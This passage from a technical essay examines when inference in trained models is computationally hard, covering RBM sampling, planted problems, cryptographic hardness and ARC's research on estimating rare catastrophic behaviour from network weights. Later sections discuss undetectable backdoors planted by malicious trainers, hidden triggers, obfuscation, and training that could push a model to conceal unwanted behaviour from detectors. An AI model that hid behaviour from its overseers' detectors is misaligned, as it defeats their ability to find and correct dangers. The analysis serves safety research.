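which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 50 at β = 0.9. Two models become distinguishable with 1,000 samples when their values of β differ by about 1/√(1000·I), which is 0.022 at β = 0.5 and 0.0045 at β = 0.9. A given range of β therefore contains five times as many distinguishable models near 0.9 as near 0.5. If a fitting procedure is about equally likely to return any of the distinguishable models, most of its results will lie near the critical point, even if nothing about the data is special.

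Others think the cause lies in the data. Thierry Mora and William Bialek reviewed examples from neurons, proteins and flocks of birds in 2011, and suggested that living systems may really operate near critical points. In 2014, David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta weakened this interpretation by showing that one of the main statistical signs of criticality appears without fine-tuning when a fluctuating hidden variable influences all the units at once. For pixels, this variable could be illumination, which varies from photograph to photograph.

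The work on RBMs supports part of each view. In the two-group model, a well-trained RBM ends at the data's own value of β, so the data determine where it stops. But it passes through the critical point because training starts from small weights, and the data need only contain separate groups for this to happen. If the data are strongly grouped, the trained model ends well beyond the transition, where Gibbs sampling is much slower than at the critical point.

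### Starting the sampler from data

When the delay comes from crossing between groups, a sampler that starts in all the groups doesn't need to cross. For example, a single Gibbs chain gets stuck on the triangle of spins with couplings of +5. But given 100 fair samples from that model, about half all up and half all down, running a short chain from each estimates the probability of a spin being up with an error of about 5 percentage points, even though hardly any of the chains switch between all up and all down.

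Frederic Koehler, Holden Lee and Thuy-Duong Vuong proved a general version of this in 2024. Suppose the distribution consists of k groups and the chain mixes quickly within each one. Starting chains from about k/ε² fair samples, up to logarithmic factors, is then enough to produce new samples with an error of ε. For ten groups and an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 samples. The result still holds when the learned model has some error, including the error from fitting an Ising model by pseudolikelihood. Mixing time doesn't measure this kind of tractability because it is defined for the worst starting point.

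The guarantee requires that the training data resemble fair samples from the trained model. The RBMs that Decelle and colleagues trained by contrastive divergence violate this condition. Chains started from training images and chains started from noise never reached the same distribution, so a sampler started from the data would have made a badly fitted model look better than it was. If a model puts substantial probability on a group of configurations absent from the data, a sampler started from the data will not find them.

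Conditioning also makes suitable starting points harder to find. If someone fixes the left half of an image, sampling should start from images with exactly that left half, but a training set of 60,000 digits will rarely contain any. The data can help locate the model's main groups, but they contain little information about the configurations that matter for a rare event.

### Sampling along the training trajectory

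The history of training can help with sampling, as the data can. Parallel tempering, an older method, runs copies of a model at several temperatures and occasionally swaps their configurations. The hot copies move freely between groups of configurations, and the swaps carry these configurations to the cold copies. Béreux and colleagues explain that this often fails for strongly grouped data, because a whole group can vanish abruptly as the temperature changes. Copies on either side of that temperature then have few likely configurations in common, so the method rejects almost every swap.

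During training, by contrast, the groups separate gradually. Béreux and colleagues therefore replace the temperatures with copies of the RBM saved at different stages of training, and call the method parallel trajectory tempering. If model A holds configuration x and model B holds y, the standard rule accepts a swap with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;e^{\,E_A(x)+E_B(y)-E_A(y)-E_B(x)}\Big).$$

Both partition functions cancel. A configuration can move back to an early model, where crossing between groups is easy, and return to the final model in a different group. Béreux and colleagues report that this method is significantly faster than Gibbs sampling, ordinary parallel tempering and a recent method that uses a stack of smaller RBMs. Dabelow and Ueda had doubted that modified samplers would generally reduce the total computation, but noted that nobody had made a detailed comparison.

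The trajectory also helps with the partition function. For two successive models with energies E₁ and E₂,

$$\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}=\Big\langle e^{\,E_1(x)-E_2(x)}\Big\rangle_{x\sim p_1},$$

so fair samples from the earlier model give the ratio, and the estimate is accurate if the models are similar. At the start of training, when the units are almost independent, Z is easy to compute, and multiplying the ratios carries the value forward to the final model. Béreux and colleagues use the gradual change of the model in this way to estimate the likelihood during training. In cases where they could check the answer, their estimates were more accurate than those of costlier standard methods.

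They also avoid the earliest transitions. Before training begins, principal component analysis finds the data's main directions, and a convex optimisation then fits an RBM whose weight matrix contains only those directions. The model's energy depends on only a few numbers, one per direction, so the model is easy to sample without a Markov chain. Ordinary training continues from there. Starting this way helped most with strongly grouped data such as genetic variants. For the full MNIST dataset, which shows no clear gaps along its main components, longer chains alone were enough to train a good model.

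These shortcuts use information that the hardness theorems do not provide. In Long and Servedio's proof, the algorithm receives only a weight matrix, and the hard part is finding the configurations with the largest weight. With a trained RBM, the data show roughly where many of those configurations are, and the saved models connect them to a distribution that is easy to sample. The slow mixing measured so far is therefore compatible with easy inference, and in the smallest models inference was certainly easy. Measurements of one sampler on models of fixed size could not establish NP-hardness.

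No theorem guarantees that the saved models overlap enough for the swaps to work, or that training will avoid abrupt transitions. Bachtis and colleagues warn that changing parameters such as the biases could cause such a transition. Anyone with only the final weights, and not the data or the earlier models, would have to find the separate groups some other way.

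## Planted and cryptographic constructions, and whether training can produce them

Graph colouring, like counting independent sets, can make inference hard without finely tuned weights. A proper colouring gives each node of a graph one of q colours so that no two neighbours match. As an MRF, the problem needs only one weight function, which is 0 if the two ends of an edge match and 1 otherwise. A fair sample from this model is a random proper colouring, so anyone who can sample from it can colour the graph.

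### Hiding a colouring in a random graph

To get difficult instances that are guaranteed to have a solution, researchers plant one by choosing it first and then adding only constraints that it satisfies. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) give every node a random colour and then join random pairs of nodes with different colours until each node has c neighbours on average. They call the planting quiet when the hidden colouring leaves the graph's other properties unchanged.

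A random graph with N nodes and no planted colouring has about cN/2 edges, and a random colouring gives the two ends of an edge different colours with probability 1 − 1/q. The expected number of proper colourings is therefore about

$$q^N\Big(1-\frac{1}{q}\Big)^{cN/2}.$$

For 1,000 nodes, five colours and c = 15, this is about 10^-28, so an ordinary random graph of that density almost certainly has no proper colouring. A planted graph of the same density has at least one, but a solver still has to find one.

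Whether it can do so depends on how faint hints spread through the graph. Suppose each neighbour of a node leans slightly towards its own hidden colour. The neighbours' colours cover all the q − 1 colours that the node does not have, so their leanings largely cancel. What remains is a lean away from the node's colour, with 1/(q − 1) of the original strength. Belief propagation turns this into a lean towards the node's own colour and weakens it by the same factor again. With c neighbours, each step multiplies the hint by

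$$\frac{c}{(q-1)^2}.$$

For five colours, hints strengthen only if c exceeds 16. They strengthen by 6% per step at c = 17 and fade at c = 15.

Krzakala and Zdeborová found the same threshold in experiments. Above a density of 16, a solver based on belief propagation finds a colouring in linear time. Unplanted graphs stop being colourable at some density below 14.5, by the formula above. Between that density and 16, several of the best solvers of the time, including simulated annealing, failed to find the planted colouring in polynomial time. Algorithms that make local changes do no better when matching neighbours are penalised rather than forbidden, so the difficulty does not come from the zeros in the weight function. With three colours, planted graphs are easy to colour at every density.

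Careless planting reveals the hidden solution. Suppose someone hides an assignment in a logical formula by drawing three-term clauses at random from those that the assignment satisfies. Of the eight ways to place the "not"s in a clause, the assignment satisfies seven, and any given term is true in four of those seven. A variable that occurs in 1,000 clauses therefore appears in the form that matches its hidden value about 571 times, so a majority vote reveals the value. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, point out that this method solves such formulas in linear time.

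A quiet version uses only the four patterns in which an odd number of terms are true. Each term is then true half the time, and any two terms are independent. For clauses of k terms on n variables, statistical-query algorithms can't distinguish these formulas from random ones until there are about n^(k/2) clauses, which is a million for n = 10,000 and k = 3. Feldman and colleagues proved this for one hidden solution, and Ahmadi and colleagues extend it to several. Requiring an odd number of true terms is a parity constraint, so Gaussian elimination still recovers the assignment, though a small amount of noise can prevent this. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) describes another procedure, whose formulas have the same distribution as random ones below a threshold density.

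The evidence that these problems are hard is weaker than an NP-hardness proof. It consists mostly of failures by known algorithms, or of proofs that one class of algorithms fails. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes a popular conjecture that if low-degree polynomials can't distinguish a planted distribution from a uniform one, no efficient algorithm can, provided that the planted distribution is symmetric and includes some noise. Mao constructs random graphs in which any small group of edges, up to roughly (log n)² of them, behaves exactly like independent fair coin flips. A test based on the rank of a matrix still recognises these graphs in time proportional to n², even after noise has changed a small fraction of the edges. The construction uses error-correcting codes, so it doesn't make planted colouring any easier, but it shows that a problem can be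 easy even when a broad class of algorithms fails on it.

There is better evidence that some planted problems are hard. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reviews proofs that many statistical problems are at least as hard as planted clique, or as worst-case lattice problems that cryptographers rely on. A planted clique problem starts with a random graph in which each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 1/2, then adds all the missing edges within a secret group of k nodes. In a graph with a million nodes, fully connected groups that arise by chance have at most a little over 30 members, so an algorithm with unlimited time could find a planted group of 100. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find the group when k is far below the square root of the number of nodes, which is 1,000 in this example.

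### Labels observed through noise

A planted solution can also make inference easy. *How Hard is Inference for Structured Prediction?* (Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2015) studies a grid of N pixels, each with a hidden label of +1 or −1. The observer receives a report of whether each pair of neighbouring labels agrees, which is wrong with probability p, and a report of each pixel's label, which is wrong with probability q. Given these reports, the labels follow an Ising model on the grid, with couplings set by the pair reports and fields set by the pixel reports. Exact inference in such models is NP-hard in the worst case.

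Their algorithm first ignores the pixel reports and finds the labelling that agrees with as many pair reports as possible, which takes polynomial time on a grid. Reversing every label leaves this agreement unchanged, so the algorithm then chooses between the labelling and its reverse by a majority vote of the pixel reports. The expected number of wrong labels is at most proportional to p²N, and no algorithm, however slow, can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

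The algorithm works because large mistakes need many false reports. If it mislabels a connected region, at least half of the pair reports along the region's boundary must be false, since otherwise flipping the region would improve the agreement. An interior pixel has four neighbours, so mislabelling it alone requires at least two false reports, which has probability about 6p². Larger regions have longer boundaries, so mislabelling them requires more. For p up to 0.017, the main term in the bound on the number of wrong labels is 8p²N, where N is the number of pixels. With a million pixels and p = 0.01, that is 800 wrong labels.

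To see whether real problems look like this, Globerson and colleagues examined a model that Domke had trained on 200 photographs from the horse dataset used by Meshi and colleagues. In the test images, the learned pair weights disagreed with the correct labels for about 3% of neighbouring pairs (ignoring weak weights), and the pixel weights disagreed for about 20% of pixels. On the two images they display, a relaxation-based algorithm found the most likely labelling and proved that it was optimal, and only 1.1% and 1.6% of the pixels were wrong.

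The theorem guarantees a labelling close to the truth, which is less than exact inference but enough to separate a horse from its background. Computing the model's own probabilities, including the probabilities of its mistakes, still requires solving the original problem. The first step also relies on the grid to be efficient. On expanders, graphs in which every group of nodes has many edges to the rest, the same method would still give few errors, but Globerson and colleagues have no efficient way to carry it out.

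Both the grid model and the quiet colouring contain a hidden solution. In the grid model, every pair report gives useful evidence about two labels, but in the colouring below c = 16, every hint becomes too weak before it can be combined with enough others. A model trained to predict labels from inputs gets a low loss only if the inputs carry strong evidence about the labels, so the grid model is the better guide to the questions the trained model learned to answer. It is a poor guide to questions such as which inputs, if any, lead to a particular output. Training doesn't reward the model for making such questions easy, and their answers may be as hard to find as a planted colouring.

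### Hard models that are easy to sample

Bogdanov and colleagues consider a version of the SAMP problem in which small circuits can sample both models almost perfectly. Even in this version, an efficient algorithm that could determine which model produced a set of samples would break every pseudorandom generator. This addresses an objection they raise to their own hardness results, that nature has to run efficiently, so an accurate model of a natural process should at least be easy to sample.

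A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Here the seed has n bits and the output has n + 1. The proof uses a circuit that takes x and y and outputs 1 exactly when y is the generator's output for the seed x. The lemma that turns circuits into MRFs then gives a model whose visible nodes show y and whose hidden nodes include the seed. Anyone can sample the visible nodes by running the generator on a random seed.

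In the comparison model, the visible nodes are n + 1 fair coins. The generator has only 2^n seeds, so it can produce at most half of the 2^(n+1) possible strings, and the two distributions are at least 1/2 apart. Telling them apart from samples would mean breaking the generator. Pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do, so this argument needs only the basic assumption of cryptography, and the full theorem needs a weaker one.

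Efficient sampling therefore does not guarantee easy inference, even for MRFs. But the weights in this proof encode a circuit that a theorist chose, and fitting a model to samples could not produce those weights. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields*. If one-way functions exist, then for any efficient learning algorithm there are MRFs with hidden nodes that it cannot learn to imitate from samples of the visible ones. However one pairs the learner's outputs with true samples, the two differ in about half their bits on average, as random strings would. An exponential-time algorithm could learn these models from a modest number of samples, so the samples contain the necessary information.

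This limit, unlike those on statistical queries, also covers learners that use individual examples in any way. Cryptography hides the seed from the trainer as well as from anyone who later studies the model. The limit does not apply if the training data include the seeds.

### Two primes and their product

Suppose a language model trains on lines of text that each contain two random 300-digit primes, the smaller first, followed by their product. Because the primes come before the product, predicting the product takes only multiplication. If the model learns to multiply, it can write similar new lines as easily as any other text.

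Now suppose someone fixes the product and wants to sample the start of the line from the model's conditional distribution. Only one pair of primes has that product, so sampling correctly would mean factoring a 600-digit number. Rejection sampling would need about 10^594 draws, and factoring the number directly is also infeasible. Arnon and colleagues' result about writing factors relies on the same asymmetry.

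In this argument, the weights come from ordinary training on correct arithmetic, not from a hostile designer. Inference is hard because the task is to recover the factors from the product, while the model writes the factors first. The argument assumes that training can teach the model to multiply numbers whose product is too large to factor, and to do so accurately enough for a product to identify its factors. It matters for real models only if real data contain computations of this kind and someone needs to infer the inputs from the outputs.

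Conditioning would reveal the factors even if the model rarely multiplied correctly. Roughly one 600-digit number in a million is the product of two 300-digit primes. If the model writes the right product 1% of the time and otherwise writes a random 600-digit number, a given product comes from its true factors about 10,000 times as often as from all other pairs combined.

A model that gets 590 digits right and guesses the other ten does not meet the requirement, because it writes the correct product only once in 10^10 lines. Given the product, almost all the probability would fall on the about 8,500 other pairs whose products match it in those 590 digits. Conditioning on the product would then no longer amount to factoring it, although it might still be hard.

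In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) ran the example on a small scale, training a transformer with about 400 million parameters on 100 million lines with primes below 100,000. The model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, but imperfectly. Its average loss on the product was 4.55 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0 for perfect multiplication. A loss of 4.55 nats corresponds to giving the right product a probability of about 1%.

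A second model of the same design trained on the same lines in reverse. The product gave this model less than one bit of information about the larger prime. Given the larger prime as well, it found the smaller one almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide but not to factor. It failed to factor even though the training set must have contained many pairs of primes more than once, since there are only about 46 million such pairs.

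These results concern what training can learn, not how hard the inference is. A program can factor any of these products almost instantly by trying to divide it by each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. Anyone who recognised that the forward model's weights perform multiplication could do the same without training a backward model.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found a small asymmetry in ordinary text. At the model size used in the prime experiment, models that predict the previous word had a loss 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French than models that predict the next word. The gap grew with context length. They suggest that computations that are easier in one direction than the other may contribute to it. We can infer little about the worst cases from this small average gap, since a few passages could be extremely hard to reverse while most are easy in both directions.

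More recent experiments show when training succeeds at the forward step. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two 4-digit numbers. Trained only on the numbers and their products, a two-layer network got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Both learned the outer digits of the product but not the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits and on the carries from earlier positions. Their losses on the middle digits stopped improving even though these were the only errors left.

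The two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues included the worked steps in the training data at first, then removed them a few at a time. It learned to compute products of single digits, store them at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them when needed. It also reached perfect accuracy without worked steps in the data when an additional training loss made it predict the running sum for each digit. In both cases the network could represent multiplication from the start, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights.

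*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that standard transformers barely generalise to multiplications longer than those they trained on. It attributes the difficulty to how the computation is laid out. Each step of long multiplication on paper uses only two digits and a carry, so a suitable layout turns a global problem into a series of local ones. The running products that make parity learnable have the same effect.

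Including the working does not make the backward question easier, because someone who fixes only the final product would have to recover the working along with the primes. A model could therefore plausibly learn to multiply large primes from worked examples. These experiments support the assumption that training can teach the forward step, but they tested it only on numbers that are trivial to factor.

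The same distinction applies to pseudorandom generators. If a generator is secure, no efficient training method can learn to predict its outputs from earlier outputs alone, because a successful predictor would be a test that breaks the generator. If the data also include each seed and every intermediate step of the computation, each step can be easy to predict. A model that learned all the steps could run the generator, but recovering the seed from the final output would still be infeasible.

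It is unclear how often models could learn such computations from real data. Textbooks contain many worked multiplications, but most of the products are easy to factor. The backward question is hard only if the unknown input has too many possible values to try and the output gives no useful partial hints about it. The rule must also appear often enough that learning it noticeably reduces the loss. Large collections of text and code may contain examples that meet all these conditions, but most text does not obviously meet them.

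The backward answer also matters only to someone asking about causes, such as which earlier text could make a model produce a particular rare output.

### Obfuscated programs

Cryptography can also hide how a whole program works. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program as a new one that behaves identically. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one might calculate its answers while the other looks them up in a table. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

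The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops methods for estimating a model's behaviour from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes obfuscation as preventing an efficient observer from learning anything from a program's code beyond its input-output behaviour. This is stronger than the formal definition requires. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this stronger property for every program, because some programs' code inevitably reveals more than their outputs do.

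Even the weaker definition, together with a pseudorandom generator, implies that no efficient algorithm can always tell a program that never outputs 1 from one that outputs 1 on a secret input. Neural networks can implement any such program, so the same is true of some networks. ARC concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and hopes to avoid the problem by watching the weights form during training.

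Obfuscation can hide whether a network has a very rare behaviour, which inputs cause that behaviour, and how the network computes its answers. Anyone can still estimate the network's common behaviour by running it.

Known obfuscators also produce programs far too large for practical use. Someone has to run an obfuscator deliberately, and gradient descent does not apply one to the weights. Whether it could produce similarly unreadable weights another way depends on what training rewards.

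### Who chooses the parameters

A hostile trainer can choose the weights freely, like the adversary in a worst-case theorem. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect. So if weights come from an untrusted source, passing an efficient inspection does not in general guarantee that they have no backdoor. The theorem does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable, and a careless attacker may leave obvious traces.

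An honest trainer wants only a low loss on the data. If the data are outputs of a secure generator with the seeds removed, efficient training cannot learn the generator, so the model does not acquire its hard inference problems. If the data show a one-way computation in the forward direction, training may learn it, and nobody will be able to efficiently answer some questions about the model's inputs given its outputs. This hardness comes from learning the data well, so the trainer couldn't remove it without making the model worse. This is the strongest reason to doubt that honest training always avoids the hard regime, but it is still an argument about what could happen, because the experiments have not reached numbers that are hard to factor.

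A trainer may also unintentionally pressure a model to hide something. Suppose training penalises an unwanted behaviour whenever a detector finds signs of it in the weights or internal activity. Weights that don't produce the behaviour avoid the penalty, but so do weights that produce it without triggering the detector. If the behaviour also helps lower the rest of the loss, training may favour the weights that conceal it. ARC considers this kind of pressure a reason to trust natural data more than a model's parameters. Gradient descent has optimised the parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing comparable has shaped natural data.

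The theorems about hostile trainers do not determine how far this process can go. Evading one detector is much easier than evading every efficient detector, so training could defeat the detector in use without producing anything that resembles cryptography, and another method might then find the hidden behaviour easily. Gradient descent would have to find something like a one-way function to evade all efficient methods, and partial progress towards one might bring no reward. The difficulty of learning multiplication without worked steps suggests that this would be a serious obstacle, but doesn't prove that gradient descent could never overcome it.

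Gradient descent might not have to discover cryptography, because a capable model could have learned about it from text. But a secret key stored in the weights would not hide anything from someone who can read them, because that person could also find the key. The weights would have to contain only a way to check the secret, and the secret itself would have to be kept elsewhere. A hostile trainer can keep the secret, but a model whose weights are all open to inspection has no obvious place to put it.

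## What the uncertainty means for predicting a model from its weights

Interpretability researchers try to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internals. Running the model is usually enough to predict common behaviour, however hard the weights are to analyse. Analysing the weights is worthwhile mainly for questions that running the model can't settle, such as whether it would do something disastrous in conditions testers never tried.

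How well developers can predict a model from its weights depends on the kind of weights training produces. If trained weights have structure that an efficient algorithm can find, developers could estimate the chance of a disaster before one happened and train the model to reduce it. If the structure is visible only while it forms, someone who follows the training run could still make that estimate, but an inspector who receives only the finished weights would have to rely on testing. If some questions about trained models are as hard as factoring, no analysis will answer them, and developers will need other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's outputs.

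ARC is betting that the structure exists and that someone can find it. It states its assumptions precisely enough to compare them with the hardness theorems.

### Three one-in-a-million events

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. A detector, perhaps a group of other AI systems that investigate at length, labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers look for input distributions that make catastrophes more likely, and train the model to avoid catastrophic outputs. This requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe under each distribution. If that probability is tiny, the estimate from sampling will almost always be zero.

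Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it fires only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10^-6)³ = 10^-18. ARC says this estimate takes roughly 3 million samples, a million for each condition, compared with about 10^18 for sampling catastrophes directly.

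Three million samples is a bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples. With 100 million samples per condition, each rate would be accurate to about 10% and the product to about 17%. This would still take about three billion times fewer samples than waiting for one catastrophe.

The estimate depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden trigger, present in one input in a trillion, makes all three true together. Each condition's separate rate rises by only a millionth of its value, too little to detect with any feasible sample, but the probability of a catastrophe rises to about 10^-12, a million times the estimate. Only the analysis of the weights could rule out such a trigger.

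### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator given a network's weights and a short explanation of them can be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

Let M be the network, θ its weights and x a random input. The network also receives a second input c, the context. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and that all weights θ have an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, that meet three conditions for every tolerance ε. The estimator may take only about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its error must satisfy

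$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big],$$

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. And the estimator must be mechanistic. For a behaviour that occurs half the time and ε = 0.01, the estimator gets the time of 10,000 runs and may have a typical error of 0.005.

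ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^30 inputs, and the estimator's explanation of the network gives no reason to expect any output except 0. The network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred inputs it has checked and answers 100/2^30, about one in ten million. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that this fact has a short explanation, but the estimator isn't allowed to answer 1 without that explanation.

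ARC argues that deduction could keep up with sampling because any discrepancy large enough for samples to detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. The calculation may not account for a shared input. For example, the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" outputs 1 with probability 1/8, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16. An explanation can specify that x₂ is repeated. Or the output may depend on only ten of the bits, and be 1 in 49% of their 1,024 combinations by chance. The explanation then only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination.

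If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it assumes half of the others give 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The gain is small because this part of the circuit's behaviour has no structure to exploit. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but it expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

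The context prevents a trivial solution. Without it, the explanation could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. With a random 100-bit context, there are 2^100 averages to estimate, far too many for the explanation to list. The bound applies to the error averaged over contexts, because a context could encode a program, and no fixed explanation could give the estimator enough information to handle every program. The principle therefore doesn't cover questions that an adversary chooses.

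It also doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems. In the model that emits 100 random bits and then a 1 if they satisfy a circuit, the probability of a final 1 can be as low as 2^-100. An estimator that returns 0 is then off by only 2^-100, far less than any practical ε. In general, returning 0 is accurate enough for any event too rare to show up in 1/ε² samples.

The matching sampling principle could therefore be true without helping to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. Such estimates need a small multiplicative error, so the estimator has to beat sampling by a wide margin. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all networks will do this on structured ones, but it has not proved this.

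### Explanations built during training

The principle is that an explanation exists, but an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights T(s), there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so E can follow the whole training run. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

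An explanation built this way can include facts that nobody could recover from the finished weights. For example, a trainer might generate a million random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. Someone who watched the search could report this, even if nobody could prove it from the weights. ARC accepts explanations that the estimator can't verify. Requiring verification would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

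ARC hopes that following the training run will also get around obfuscation, but this requires access to the whole run. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that a company might keep building on a years-old base model whose training nobody recorded. He believed ARC considered this possibly fatal to its plans.

Observing training also can't reveal answers that training never computed. For example, learning to multiply primes from worked examples doesn't involve factoring a product that someone asks about later. ARC wants its methods to handle a related case, in which a model would behave catastrophically if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. ARC would like to train this behaviour away without knowing the factors. Nobody can generate the dangerous input, so any estimate of the model's behaviour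 on it would have to come from analysing how the model responds to correct factors in general.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function to each neuron. The weights are independent random draws, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

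Cumulant propagation approximates the distribution of activations at each layer from the distribution at the layer before, without running the network on any input. Suppose a neuron adds three times one input to four times another, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the neuron then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, its average output is 5/√(2π), about 2.0.

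Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe the departures from normality with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and approximates each nonlinear function by a polynomial.

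In networks with n neurons per layer, the squared error falls roughly as 1/n^K. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version takes about 1/n as long as sampling if the target error is small enough. Sampling needs the same number of runs at any width.

The tests used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, with about 17 billion samples per network as the ground truth. At width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because its code is not optimised.

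The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3. They gave the method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, so sampling with the same computation could not measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities of about two in a million, the method's relative error was under 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million. The method made these multiplicative estimates of rare-event probabilities from the weights alone, a task that is NP-hard for worst-case weights.

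Random weights, however, are neither worst-case nor trained. Independent draws are extremely unlikely to contain a working circuit or a hidden trigger, and low-order cumulants are enough because the weights have no learned structure. The result is encouraging in the same limited way as fast mixing on random regular graphs.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks, where training begins, to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC would also need an "inductive step" that updates the explanation after each training step, which it expects to be much harder. In trained networks, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track.

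Wu and colleagues may already have run into this problem. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their own estimates of the loss instead of samples. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once training has changed the weights.

Most of ARC's other solved cases also involve randomness. ARC reports methods that compete with sampling at estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is the problem that makes inference in Bayesian networks hard. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve the estimates for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

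### Networks with trained weights

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerned two-layer networks with a very wide, random first layer and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation is likely to fail on these networks because training can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate the part of the network before its final nonlinear function. An infinite sum over products of the polynomial's coefficients then gives the cumulants ARC needs. The coefficients serve as the explanation, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside training. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, brute force can approximate the sum. ARC was still looking for a faster method for less extreme widths in 2025, so it described the work as substantial progress rather than a solution.

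ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of fully trained but tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent most time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. It studied three of them in detail:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
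| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network computes a linear function, and checked each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach fails for the largest of the three networks. For that network, they worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One of them keeps track of the largest number seen up to the previous step. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to analyse this way, and the approximations are less accurate for more complex neurons. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

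Running the network on random lists measures the same accuracy in moments. A network with 432 parameters is also too small for an asymptotic hardness theorem to explain the failure. The failure therefore shows that current methods are immature, but not whether the problem is intractable for larger networks.

In a later account of its research, ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator must account for structure in the weights, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

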